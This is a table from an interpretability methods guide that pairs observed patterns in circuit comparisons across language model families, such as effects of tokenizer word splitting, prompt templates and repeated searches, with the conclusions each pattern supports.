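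### From observed pattern to conclusion

| Observed pattern | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| A model fails on the clean prompts | None about its circuit until a suitable prompt and score show whether it can do the task |
| A difference disappears after realigning positions or scoring whole answers | The measurement caused it |
| Families differ on split words but agree on words that all of them keep whole | Splitting probably contributes, if the words are otherwise similar |
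| Families differ on prompts that all of them tokenize alike | Split words are not the cause, but the tokenizer's effect on training, the data, the architecture and the size remain possible |
| Splitting a word has a similar effect in two families | The split has an effect of its own, with no sign that the families handle it differently |
| Splitting a word has an effect in only one family | The families probably handle split words differently, for reasons still unknown |
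| A feature follows the digit rule across several families | The tokenizer is a plausible cause that needs a test with controlled models |
| A new template changes GPT-2's circuit too | The wording explains at least part of the difference |
| Two circuits in one model share few edges but work on each other's prompts | The different edges are not good evidence of different mechanisms |
| Families differ no more than repeated searches in one model | There is no evidence of a difference between the families |
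| Models trained alike except for the tokenizer differ more than repeated training runs do | The choice of tokenizer caused the difference, possibly through the amount of text the model saw |
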